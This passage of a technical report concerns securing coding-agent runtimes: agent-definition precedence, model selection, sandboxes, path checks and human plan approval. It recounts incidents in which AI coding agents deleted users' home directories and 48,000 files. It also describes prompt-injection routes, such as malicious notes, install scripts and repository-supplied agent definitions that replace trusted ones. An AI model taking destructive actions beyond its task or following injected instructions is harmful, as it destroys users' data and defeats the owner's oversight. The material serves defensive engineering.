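Project definitions override the user's own definitions of the same name. This lets a team share one definition, but it also lets a cloned repository replace a subagent that the user wrote and trusts. A project can also replace built-in agents. Claude Code's `Explore` agent can't write or edit files, but a project file with the same name overrides it and can include editing tools. The session's permission rules still apply to the replacement.

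If two files in the same `agents` folder have the same name, which one Claude Code loads depends on the order in which the filesystem returns them, so two machines with identical files could load different ones. Claude Code's `/doctor` command reports these duplicates, but a plan runner should not start until someone has removed one.

Plugin agents cause fewer collisions because their names include the plugin's name, as in `my-plugin:reviewer`, and ordinary names can't contain a colon. A registry could add the source to every agent's name in the same way, so that a plan that asks for `company:publisher` would never get a publisher from the repository.

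Saved workflows have a similar problem. A project's workflow runs in place of a personal one with the same name. Anthropic lets users allow a saved workflow by name, with a rule such as `Workflow(release-audit)`. A user who wrote that rule for a personal script could unintentionally approve a repository's script with the same name.

The coordinator example avoids most of these collisions because its definitions come from the `--agents` flag. Project files can't override them, but an administrator's definitions can. Definitions that a program passes through the Agent SDK also take precedence over files with the same name.

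### Write access to the definitions folder

Priority rules don't help if an agent can edit the file that takes priority. The next delegation would use the edited definition, even though the plan still contained the same approved name (see the section on checking plans).

The permission mode determines whether anyone sees an edit to a subagent definition before it is made. `acceptEdits` mode normally allows edits in the working directory without a prompt. That directory usually contains the project's definitions folder but not the user's own, `~/.claude/agents/`.

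According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code never automatically approves writes to a list of protected paths, except in `bypassPermissions` mode and in plan-mode sessions where `bypassPermissions` is available. Owners who rely on this protection should confirm that their installed version's list includes the definitions folders, which they can test by asking for a harmless edit there in `acceptEdits` mode. A deny rule against editing the folders is safer, because deny rules apply in every mode.

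A prompt or a deny rule for the editing tools won't prevent every change to the file. If the owner allows `npm install` and npm runs an install script from a malicious package, that script can write to `.claude/agents/` without using Claude's editing tools. Keeping the definitions where the agents' processes can't write also protects against this.

Claude Code doesn't always reload definitions during a session. It watches only folders that existed when the session started, so the first definition in a new folder has no effect until a restart. With `--disable-slash-commands`, it doesn't watch the folders at all. In both cases the file stays on disk, so the next session may load it.

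### Trust in definitions from projects and plugins

A project definition can contain hooks and servers, both of which can run programs on the user's machine. Claude Code therefore ignores them until the user trusts the folder the definition came from. Before version 2.1.238, it loaded servers from a project's agent files without checking whether the user trusted the folder.

Trusting a parent folder doesn't satisfy the rule, and neither does the automatic trust that a non-interactive session gets for hooks in settings files. A folder from another repository, added with `--add-dir`, needs its own approval. However, if a definition refers by name to a server that the user has already configured, Claude Code connects the subagent to it without checking whether the folder is trusted, even though the user may never have reviewed the subagent.

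Skipping a server leaves the subagent with fewer tools, whereas skipping a hook can leave it with fewer restrictions, as the previous section noted.

Trust also applies to a folder, not to a particular version of its files. Claude Code records it in the user's configuration under the folder's path. If a colleague later adds a server to one of the definitions, the earlier decision seems to cover that server too. A stricter design would store a hash of each approved definition and prompt the user again when the file changes.

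For subagents from plugins, Claude Code ignores `mcpServers` as well as the `hooks` and `permissionMode` fields mentioned earlier. Plugin authors can still supply hooks and servers in separate files, which apply whenever the plugin is enabled, not only while the subagent runs. Users therefore can't infer much about what the whole plugin can do from the restriction on subagent files. The restriction also stops applying if a user copies the agent file into a project or personal folder, which Anthropic suggests for people who need the ignored fields.

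### What the model can set on each call

When Claude starts a subagent, it calls a tool named `Agent`. Anthropic's *Agent SDK reference* gives the complete list of inputs:

| Input | Possible values | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `description`, `prompt` | text | The task |
| `subagent_type` | a name | The definition to use |
| `model` | `sonnet`, `opus`, `haiku`, `fable` | The model |
| `effort` | `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh`, `max` | How much effort the model puts in |
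| `run_in_background` | true or false | Whether Claude waits for the result |
| `name` | text | A label for sending the agent messages |
| `isolation` | `worktree`, `remote` | Whether it runs in a separate copy or a cloud session |
| `team_name`, `mode` | various | Nothing; Claude Code ignores both |

There is no input for tools, servers, hooks or an arbitrary directory. The main way Claude can get a different set of tools is by choosing a different name, which is why the registry is so important.

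Two of the less obvious inputs, `run_in_background` and `name`, can also change what a subagent may do. A subagent gets fewer built-in tools in the background than in the foreground. If the user has turned on agent teams, giving a subagent a `name` usually launches it as a team member, which works in the main session's directory unless the call itself also passes `isolation`. This happens even if the subagent's owner set `isolation: worktree` in its definition to keep it in a separate copy of the repository.

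The `Workflow` tool starts a whole script and has a different set of inputs:

| Input | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| `script` | The text of a new script |
| `name` | A built-in or saved workflow |
| `scriptPath` | A script file on disk |
| `args` | Data for the script |
| `resumeFromRunId` | An earlier run to continue |
| `title`, `description` | Nothing; Claude Code ignores both |

Claude has to supply at least one of the first three. If it supplies several, `scriptPath` takes precedence. None of these inputs specifies a model, but the script can specify one for each agent it starts. Claude Code treats that choice like the `model` input of a single `Agent` call. It also withholds the `Workflow` tool from subagents, so an agent inside a plan can't use it to start another workflow.

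### Which model runs

When several places specify a model for a subagent, Claude Code uses the first one it finds in this order:

1. the model that Claude passes in the call
2. the `model` field in the subagent's definition
3. the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL`
4. the model of the conversation or subagent that started it

Giving the call precedence over the definition is useful because the planner can estimate the difficulty of the specific task, while the definition covers a general kind of work. It also lets users ask Claude to use a smaller model for an easy stage without editing any files. If the definition always took precedence, Claude couldn't do this for a subagent with its own `model` setting.

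`model: haiku` in a subagent definition is only a default, so Claude can still run the subagent on Opus even if the owner chose Haiku to limit costs. A plan's request can only remove tools from those in the definition. Models can't be combined by intersection in this way, so the owner needs a separate rule about which models are acceptable.

Claude Code has two such rules. An owner can set `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL_FORCE` to 1 along with the environment variable in the list. Claude Code then ignores the `model` fields in definitions, and Claude can't pass a model in a call. The setting also covers workflow agents, but forks keep their parent's model. An organisation can instead set an allowlist called `availableModels`.

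If the allowlist blocks a requested model, Claude Code substitutes another. For a family name such as `opus`, it first looks for the newest permitted version in that family, if the provider supports this. Otherwise it uses the model in the environment variable if there is one, and then the model of the parent conversation. The following cases assume that the main conversation runs on Sonnet and the test runner's definition contains `model: haiku`:

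| Model in Claude's call | Owner's rule | Model that runs |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | Haiku |
| `opus` | none | Opus |
| `opus` | Haiku forced | Haiku |
| `opus` | Allowlist with Sonnet and Haiku only | Sonnet |

In the last case, Claude Code doesn't fall back to Haiku, the model set in the subagent's definition, even though the allowlist permits it. The test runner still complies with the organisation's rule, but it doesn't use the cheaper model its owner chose.

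Substituting another model for an unavailable one keeps a long run going, which is sensible if the owner merely preferred the original model. It is riskier if the owner chose that model for safety, for example to check other agents' work. For a top-level subagent in an interactive session, Claude Code shows a warning with both model names. Programs can compare the requested model with `resolvedModel` in the result, which Anthropic describes as the model the subagent started on, while `modelsUsed` lists any changes during the run. A runtime could also let the owner mark a model as required and stop the step if that model isn't available.

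### When the planner can choose the model

Cost is the most obvious effect of a model choice and the easiest to limit. If a large model costs five times as much per task as a small one, a planner that picks the large model for 200 simple file checks makes the batch five times as expensive. The Agent SDK can cap the estimated spending of an entire query, including its subagents. Anthropic recommends enforced limits particularly for Opus 5, which delegates more readily than earlier models, because telling it to delegate less doesn't guarantee that it will.

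Experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues showed that models also differ in how safely they use the same tools. If a planner switches the publisher to a cheaper model, the publisher may therefore become more likely to misuse its access, even though its tool list hasn't changed.

Some of the runtime's safeguards also depend on the model. For example, only some models support Claude Code's `auto` mode. If a subagent's definition sets `auto` but its model doesn't support it, the subagent stays in Manual mode when started from a Manual session. That fallback is safe, but other runtimes may handle a missing safeguard differently.

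The model's name can determine who receives the data. In a runtime that connects to several companies, changing one word in a plan might send private code to a provider that the owner hasn't approved. This is less of a concern in Claude Code because the four names that Claude can pass all refer to Anthropic's models. `isolation: "remote"` matters more for data handling there, since it can move the task from the user's machine to a cloud session.

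It is therefore reasonable to let the planner choose between models that the owner has already accepted for a particular subagent. The owner should have tested each one with that subagent's tools, be satisfied with how its provider handles data, and have a spending limit in place. In the plan format from the earlier section, each registry entry could contain a short list of models, with an optional `model` field in each step:

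```python
model = step.model or entry.default_model
require(model in entry.allowed_models)
```

For the httpkit job, the test runner could have two or three permitted models. The test runner can still run code through the test suite, so its shell needs the same restrictions whichever model the planner picks. The editor reads release notes that an attacker may have written, and the publisher can push code. For both, the owner should allow only models that have done well in tests with malicious instructions, even if that leaves the planner with only one option.

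## Working directories and file paths

The first version of the httpkit plan set its subagents' working directory to `/work/shop`. The narrower format replaced that path with a name, `shop`, which the runtime looks up in the owner's registry. This prevents the planner from picking an arbitrary folder, but keeping an agent inside its assigned folder also requires the runtime to check paths correctly and the operating system to block access to everything else.

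### What a directory controls

Commands resolve relative paths from the directory they run in. `npm test` and `git push` also depend on that directory, since they test and push whichever project the subagent is in. A subagent can easily run a command in the wrong place. In Claude Code, a subagent starts in the main conversation's working directory, and Anthropic says that a `cd` command doesn't carry over from one shell call to the next. If the editor starts in `/work/shop` and runs `cd packages/api` in one call and `rm -rf build` in the next, it deletes `/work/shop/build` instead of `/work/shop/packages/api/build`.

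The working directory often also determines which edits need approval. It does in Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode and in the default preset of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands in the working directory automatically, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Under such a rule, changing `/work/shop` to `/work` in the plan also removes the approval prompts for edits in neighbouring repositories.

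The working directory affects which agent definitions and saved workflows Claude Code loads, and it determines where new workflows are saved. When a user saves a workflow to the project, Claude Code writes it to the closest existing `.claude/workflows/` folder between the working directory and the repository root.

### Naming a workspace instead of a path

The registry entry for the httpkit job might look like this:

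```json
{
  "workspaces": {
    "shop": {
      "path": "/work/shop",
      "writable": ["."],
      "read_only": [".git", ".claude"],
      "hidden": ["secrets"]
    }
  }
}
```

The runtime starts each subagent in `/work/shop`, inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The agents can change the code, but they can't write to the Git data or the agent definitions, or read the secrets folder.

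The planner can't name a folder outside the registry, but it could still select `billing` if the registry has an entry for it. The runtime should therefore accept only workspaces that the user selected when starting the run. Giving the whole plan one workspace also prevents leaks between repositories. If each step had its own workspace, one agent could read a private repository and another, working in a public one, could publish what the first agent read.

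In a large repository, the planner may have a good reason to send a subagent to a specific subfolder. The owner can allow this with an optional `subfolder` field that takes a relative path. The planner writes this path, so the runtime has to check which directory it resolves to.

### Checking a path step by step

The examples below assume that the workspace is `/work/shop`.

1. Make the path absolute, starting from the workspace and not from whatever folder the checking program happens to run in. `docs/../../billing/README.md` looks like a path in the documentation folder, but each `..` goes up one level, so it leads to `/work/billing/README.md`.
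2. Follow links. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to another path. If `/work/shop/handbook` is a link to `/work/handbook`, an agent that edits `handbook/intro.md` changes a different project.
3. Compare whole folder names. `/work/shop-backup/notes.txt` begins with the characters `/work/shop`, so a check that compares only text accepts it. A check that goes folder by folder rejects it, because `shop-backup` isn't `shop`.
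4. Repeat the check when opening the file. Suppose the runtime approves a write to `reports/today.txt`, and an install script then replaces `reports` with a link to `/work/handbook`. Without a second check, the report ends up in the handbook.

The first three steps take a few lines of Python:

```python
from pathlib import Path

def resolve_inside(path, workspace):
    root = Path(workspace).resolve(strict=True)
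    target = (root / path).resolve()
    require(target.is_relative_to(root))
    return target
```

`resolve()` follows links and handles `..` in order from left to right, as Linux and macOS do. Removing `..` from the text first can give a different path. With the link from step 2, `handbook/../notes.txt` would become `/work/shop/notes.txt`, but the operating system would open `/work/notes.txt`.

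For the fourth step, running the same function again just before opening the file shortens the gap between checking the path and opening the file, but doesn't close it. On Linux, the `openat2` system call can check that the path stays within a given folder and open the file in one operation. The gap matters more for plans than for a single agent, because parallel subagents may be changing the same folders.

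The runtime should also refuse a path it can't resolve. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that Codex has blocked such paths since version 0.150.0, and that some Linux users may see new errors because their agents had relied on the old behaviour. In its permission profiles, Codex rejects any subpath that contains `..`, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

Hard links are harder to catch than symbolic links. A hard link is a second name for the same file and has no target to follow, so `resolve()` returns a path inside the workspace even if the file also has a name outside it. Some package managers use hard links to share one copy of a library between projects, so an agent that edits an installed package may change it for other projects too.

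### Claude Code's fix for saved workflows

Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code skipped the second step when it saved a workflow. According to Anthropic, it followed symbolic links, which could put the file outside the location the user had chosen. For example, the `.claude/workflows` folder in a cloned repository could be a link to another project's folder. A user who saved a script to the cloned repository would then have added a command to the other project.

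Claude Code now shows an error instead. In a project, it does not save the file if `.claude`, `.claude/workflows` or the file itself is a symbolic link. In the user's home directory, it blocks the save only if the file itself is a link, because many people use tools that keep their settings in one place and link to them. The difference is reasonable because other people can put links in a shared repository, whereas users normally create the links in their own home directory.

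### Why a starting directory confines nothing

A working directory only sets the starting point for relative paths. A subagent that starts in `/work/shop` can still open `/work/billing/README.md` by its full path, and a shell command can reach anything the user's account can.

Willison (2025) quotes a command from a log of Claude Code deleting most of the files on a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three paths are relative to the working directory, but `~/` means the user's home directory wherever the command runs.

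Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes another case, in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When the agent tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced `~` with the path of the user's home directory. A path check on the command's text could have missed this, because a program that doesn't expand `~` as the shell does would treat it as an ordinary folder in the workspace. Docker sells container software and so has a reason to collect such stories, but the shell does expand `~` this way.

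A runtime can't find every path in a shell command by reading it, because the command may contain variables or other commands. It therefore needs a boundary that holds whatever the command does. Developers commonly separate agents with worktrees, containers and operating-system sandboxes, which give very different amounts of protection.

### What a worktree adds

A Git worktree is a separate working copy with its own folder and usually its own branch. If two agents edit files in separate worktrees, neither overwrites the other's unfinished changes, and the user can delete a failed attempt without touching the main copy. But the worktrees share the repository's history, branches and hooks, and an agent can still use the full path of any other folder.

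Claude Code runs shell commands from subagents with `isolation: worktree` inside the worktree, and a command fails if its working directory is the main checkout. This can happen if something removes the worktree while the subagent is running. The check covers the whole repository that the user launched Claude Code from. If that session was itself in a worktree, the check also covers that worktree's main checkout.

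Claude Code also checks the text of Bash commands. It blocks any command that redirects Git into the main checkout, and any command whose text doesn't show that Git will stay in the worktree, for instance because the script computes the name of the program to run. PowerShell commands get only the working-directory check, so the same setting gives less protection on Windows than on a Mac.

Both extra checks concern Git, so they don't cover a command such as `cp notes.txt /work/shop/`, which can start from the correct folder. Owners who need to rule out such writes should add a sandbox.

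### What containers and sandboxes add

Programs in a container can see only the container's own files and the folders that the owner mounts in it. If the owner mounts only `/work/shop`, the agent can't see `/work/billing`, and `~` refers to a home directory inside the container. If the owner mounts their entire home directory, the container does almost nothing to protect that directory.

OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's own credentials. The cloud version of Codex partly avoids this by removing the environment's configured secrets before the agent starts.

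An operating-system sandbox leaves files where they are and restricts what a process, and any program it starts, may do with them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Git, package managers and test runners launched by Codex all have the same limits. In the httpkit job, if the new version of httpkit has a malicious install script, the sandbox stops the script from writing to `/work/billing`. The runtime couldn't catch that write by checking paths, because no tool call mentions the folder.

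The sandbox enforces its limits when a program opens a file, so a symbolic link created a moment earlier doesn't get around them. Codex uses Apple's Seatbelt on macOS, and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. OpenAI says Codex refuses to run a command if one of these can't enforce the chosen policy. On Windows, the stronger of Codex's two native sandboxes uses separate accounts with few privileges, while the fallback isolates the network less well.

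Neither a container nor a sandbox protects the files that the agent is supposed to change, and those files can cause harm later. For example, the editor could change the test command in `package.json` while confined to `/work/shop`. If the developer then runs `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, the changed command runs with all of the developer's permissions. OpenAI gives a similar warning about build steps, package hooks and shell startup files.

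### Codex's sandbox modes

Codex has three sandbox modes. Vaughan gives their limits as of late August 2026:

| Mode | Files it can read | Files it can change | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | All | None | Blocked |
| `workspace-write` (default) | All | The workspace and `/tmp` | Blocked |
| `danger-full-access` | All | All | Open |

"All" means everything the user's account can reach. A separate approval policy determines what happens when an agent tries to go beyond its mode. Codex asks for approval under `on-request` but not under `never`.

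In `workspace-write` mode, Codex still keeps some folders in the workspace read-only, including `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. In a Git worktree, `.git is a file that points to Git data stored elsewhere, and Codex makes that location read-only too. A commit has to write there, so the publishing subagent would need permission to run outside the sandbox, but a subagent that only edits code would not.

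Owners can add more writable folders. The sample configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* makes all of `~/development` writable. This is convenient for someone who often switches projects, but an agent working on one project can then delete the others. The equivalent for the httpkit job would be making all of `/work` writable instead of only `/work/shop`. A safer line in the example's administrator file permits only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, so nobody can choose full access.

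OpenAI is also developing permission profiles, which can limit reading as well as writing. If the owner starts Codex in `/work/shop`, this profile covers most of what the httpkit editor needs:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
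"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.shop.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.shop.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

The profile starts from Codex's built-in rules for a workspace, then blocks the rest of the disk except for the folders that common tools need. It also hides `.env` files, which often contain passwords, and permits downloads from the npm registry. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for `.env` files before the sandbox starts and only to the depth set in the profile, so it could miss one in a deeply nested folder. npm keeps a cache in the user's home directory, which this profile blocks, so the owner would have to move the cache to a permitted folder.

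If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex uses the older rules instead of the entire default profile. Administrators can prevent this by publishing a list of allowed profiles.

Profiles limit only the commands that Codex runs locally. MCP servers and browser tools have their own controls, although *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example of running an MCP server under the `codex sandbox` command.

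### When path rules overlap

Owners often want to open a folder and protect something inside it, and tools differ in how they settle the conflict. Because deepagents stops at the first matching rule, this list doesn't do what its author intended:

```python
rules = [
    FilesystemPermission(operations=["read", "write"],
                         paths=["/work/shop/**"], mode="allow"),
    FilesystemPermission(operations=["write"],
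                         paths=["/work/shop/deploy/**"], mode="deny"),
    FilesystemPermission(operations=["read", "write"],
                         paths=["/**"], mode="deny"),
]
```

The owner wants the editor to be able to change anything in the shop except its deployment scripts. But `/work/shop/deploy/release.sh` matches the first rule, so the editor can change it. Swapping the first two rules fixes this, and LangChain advises putting specific rules before broad ones. The last rule is still needed because deepagents allows calls that match no rule.

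If the rules are in the right order, the agent can't get around the ban by deleting the whole project, because the library's delete tool checks every file and folder below the target and refuses the entire request if any of them is protected. In a sandbox with a shell, though, the agent could delete protected files with `rm`.

In Codex profiles, the rule with the most specific path takes precedence, regardless of order. If two rules name the same path, `deny` takes precedence. A profile can therefore deny `~/Documents` and still make `~/Documents/codex` writable, so an owner who reads only the `deny` rule would wrongly conclude that the agent can't change anything in `~/Documents`.

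Combining settings from several files can also widen access. If an organisation's configuration and a user's configuration each add a workspace folder to the same profile, Codex makes both folders available. Because the folders are combined as a union, unlike tool grants, which follow an intersection rule, an organisation that wants a firm limit has to put it in the administrator's requirements.

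### GPT-5.6 and the home directories

In July 2026, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, according to *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. The developer Bruno Lemos said that it had deleted his production database. OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that most cases happened in full-access mode, with neither the sandbox nor automatic review turned on (quoted in Willison, 2026). He explained that the model tried to change `HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

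Sottiaux's explanation doesn't include the exact commands, but a harmless pair shows how easily this can happen:

```bash
HOME=/tmp/build npm test
echo "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME` only for the test run. The second line prints the real home directory, which a cleanup command in its place would delete.

The model chose the wrong path while it was working, and the user had already given it access to everything. The planner's choice of directory had little to do with the mistake. An agent could start in the right folder and still make it, so a workspace name in the plan would not have helped by itself.

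Codex's default sandbox would have prevented most of the damage, because it blocks deletions outside the workspace and temporary folders. If the project was inside the home directory, the agent could still have deleted the project's working files, but not its Git data, so the user could have recovered anything already committed. An administrator could have kept the sandbox on by ruling out full access. Automatic review might also have caught the command, but it uses a model to judge risk and examines only actions that already need approval.

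Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's report better than it fits Lemos's. A mistake about `HOME` can destroy a database only if the database's files are in the home directory. If the agent connected to a database on another machine, the relevant controls were the network block and the credentials the agent could access.

OpenAI accepted that the model should not delete user files even without protection, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the company planned extra safeguards and would steer users towards safer modes. OpenAI also said that using the system prompt to urge the model to be especially persistent made destructive actions more likely. Owners who do this for unattended runs have even more reason to keep the sandbox on.

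*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case from 4 August in which a Windows user asked Codex to audit its old session files and it deleted the user's home directory. According to Vaughan, the command came from Codex's own instructions about safe deletion, which were stored in one of those files and which Bash ran as code.

### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a coding agent deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes while repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises a TechRadar report and doesn't name the agent, so the details are less certain than those of the July cases.

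One of the agent's jobs was to rebuild a testing environment that contained Windows junctions, which link one folder to another. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted what it found. It also damaged the project's Git data so badly that the file history could not be recovered.

The agent apparently started from the folder it was supposed to rebuild, so the starting path may have been correct. But links inside that folder led elsewhere, and the agent's account had permission to delete the files there. Checking only the starting path would therefore not have been enough. A safe deletion tool checks each entry on reaching it and removes a junction without touching the folder it points to.

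A sandbox would have stopped the deletion only if its writable area had excluded the live files. If the workspace contained both the testing environment and the live files, a mode like `workspace-write` would have let the agent delete both. The owner could have prevented this by registering the testing environment as its own workspace and making nothing else writable. A container with only that folder mounted would also have worked, because the junctions could not have reached the live files.

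If the Git data had been read-only, as it is by default in Codex, the history should have survived even if the live files were lost. A copy of the repository on another machine would also have preserved the history, and people on Reddit criticised the developer for not having one.

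## What a person can judge when approving a plan

Sandboxes and tool grants limit what agents can do, but they can't check whether a plan is what the user wanted. A runtime can prompt a person to check this before the first agent starts. Their answer is useful only if they have seen the parts of the plan that matter and the runtime then executes that same plan.

### What a written plan gives a reviewer

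When an agent delegates turn by turn, it chooses each subagent after reading the last one's result, so a reviewer can see only the next request. With a written plan, the reviewer can read the steps before the work starts. In the httpkit plan, for example, they can see that the publisher runs after the tests, and could notice if the test step were missing.

Claude Code writes the script of every workflow run to a file. According to Anthropic, users can read that file, compare it with the script of an earlier run, or edit it and have Claude relaunch it. They can also save a script as a command to run again. If someone changes one line of a saved upgrade script, a reviewer who knows the old version only has to judge that line. Comparing scripts helps much less when Claude writes a new one for each upgrade, because two scripts for the same job can differ almost everywhere.

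Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) put effort into drafting plans with their agents to reduce later review and repair. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source repositories most often contain implementation steps, files and locations, and tests. A person can therefore read such a plan and know what the agent will build, but not which credentials it will hold.

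### What Claude Code shows before a workflow runs

In the terminal, Claude Code's approval prompt lists the workflow's planned phases. The user can start the run, cancel it, add a comment to either answer, or open the raw script. Other ways of starting a workflow work differently:

| Where the run starts | What approves it | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | The user, depending on the permission mode | The planned phases, with the raw script on request |
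| Desktop app | The user, who can choose Once, Always or Deny | The workflow's name, its phases and a caution about token use |
| `claude -p` or the Agent SDK | A permission rule, the `auto` classifier, `bypassPermissions`, a hook or the host program | No workflow prompt |

A phase is a title that Claude writes in the script to group some of the agents. The httpkit script might have three, called "Upgrade", "Test and repair" and "Publish". A user can't tell from these titles that the second phase can start up to seven agents, or that it copies test output into some of their prompts. To find out, they have to read the script's JavaScript.

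The terminal prompt also offers "don't ask again", but only when the user runs a bundled, saved or plugin workflow by name. The choice applies to that workflow in that project. Claude Code doesn't offer it for a script that Claude has just written for the current task, which makes sense because nobody has seen that script run.

This option and a permission rule such as `Workflow(release-audit)` both identify a workflow by its name. Anthropic tells users to change a saved workflow by editing the file, reloading it and running the same command, and doesn't mention a new approval. Owners should therefore assume that an approval by name covers later edits, including a colleague's edit that arrives with the next `git pull`. The approval also covers different inputs. Claude can pass data to a saved workflow, such as a list of target paths, so the same script can work on different folders each time.

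### What the 93% figure measures

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Careful reviewers could also produce such a high rate. If 95 of 100 prompts are harmless, someone who judges every prompt perfectly approves 95, and someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100. To tell them apart, we would need to know what people do with requests they should refuse. The figure also concerns individual actions, such as running a shell command. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, but they evidently engage with plans more than with single commands.

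Other studies provide better evidence of careless approval. Before a small usability study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners monitored agents depended partly on time and fatigue.

Anthropic then tested this directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

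Developers working on real projects may be more careful than the testers, who had no code of their own at stake. The drop over time may reflect fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so it may also be that those who got through 50 prompts were quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with a classifier. Even so, testers refused obviously dangerous commands so rarely that there is little reason to rely on a prompt as the only safeguard.

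### How well people catch problems in plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people supervised an assistant on six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, intervene during execution, do both, or do neither. Everyone had to judge whether each plan would lead to the correct outcome.

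Across the four groups, between 75% and 97% of judgments about the tasks with correct plans were right, against only 3% to 27% for the tasks with flawed plans. The results for the 63 people who could neither edit nor intervene are the easiest to interpret:

| Task with a flawed plan | Participants who distrusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 11% | 0% |
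| Check and pay a credit card debt | 21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 10% | 44% |

People who trusted the credit card plan were usually right about the outcome, because the assistant managed to carry it out despite the flaw. The currency plan is the best test of review because it always failed. It put both exchanges into a single step, but the assistant performs only one action per step, so it skipped an exchange. A tutorial had explained this rule to the participants, but the plan looked complete, and only someone who remembered the rule could see the mistake. Reviewers of a workflow script can miss a problem in a similar way if they don't know which tools an agent gets by default.

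When participants could edit the plans, the average quality of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale. But the average quality of the three correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, because some participants introduced errors. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, an old model now, but the model's age matters less for a study of how people read plans.

Plan review can still help settle what the user wants. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people built spreadsheets with and without a plan mode. In plan mode, the agent asked questions and then presented a plan that users could edit. Participants preferred plan mode and needed less rework afterwards, but the finished spreadsheets were not notably different.

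Better displays may help people find problems, but they can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, people missed errors when they checked lists of the steps an agent had taken. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how approval changes with the information on the screen. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

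Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
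| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from the combined statement is uncertain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the combined statement. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of all unsafe requests, so the runtime still has to limit what an approved plan can do.

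### Prompts that don't exist at approval time

Approving a short command can authorise code that the reviewer never sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. A reviewer can at least open a workflow script, but the httpkit script's repair prompts don't exist until the tests have run. The reviewer can check only where the text of those prompts will come from, which agent will receive it and how many times the loop can run. None of the script's calls specifies a subagent type, so the agent that reads the failure messages has the same tools as the one that opens the pull request. A careful reviewer would ask for a repair agent that can't push commits.

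The runtime could also request a second approval once the missing text exists. For the httpkit job, the best time is just before the publisher starts, when the reviewer can read the code changes and the test report. Pausing partway needn't slow people down. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that in an experiment with 48 participants, confirmation at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% preferred it.

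### A shorter list, tied to the exact plan

Plans and previews of code changes give reviewers more information than other kinds of prompt, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. For a plan, the runtime can list only the authority that the owner doesn't already allow. Parkinson and colleagues use the term "elevated authority" for whatever authority an agent holds above a small baseline.

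Suppose the owner's default for the `shop` workspace lets agents read and edit the code and run `npm test` on a small model. The approval card for the httpkit plan could then look like this:

```text
Request:    "Upgrade httpkit to version 3"
Workspace:  shop
Agents:     3

Beyond the default
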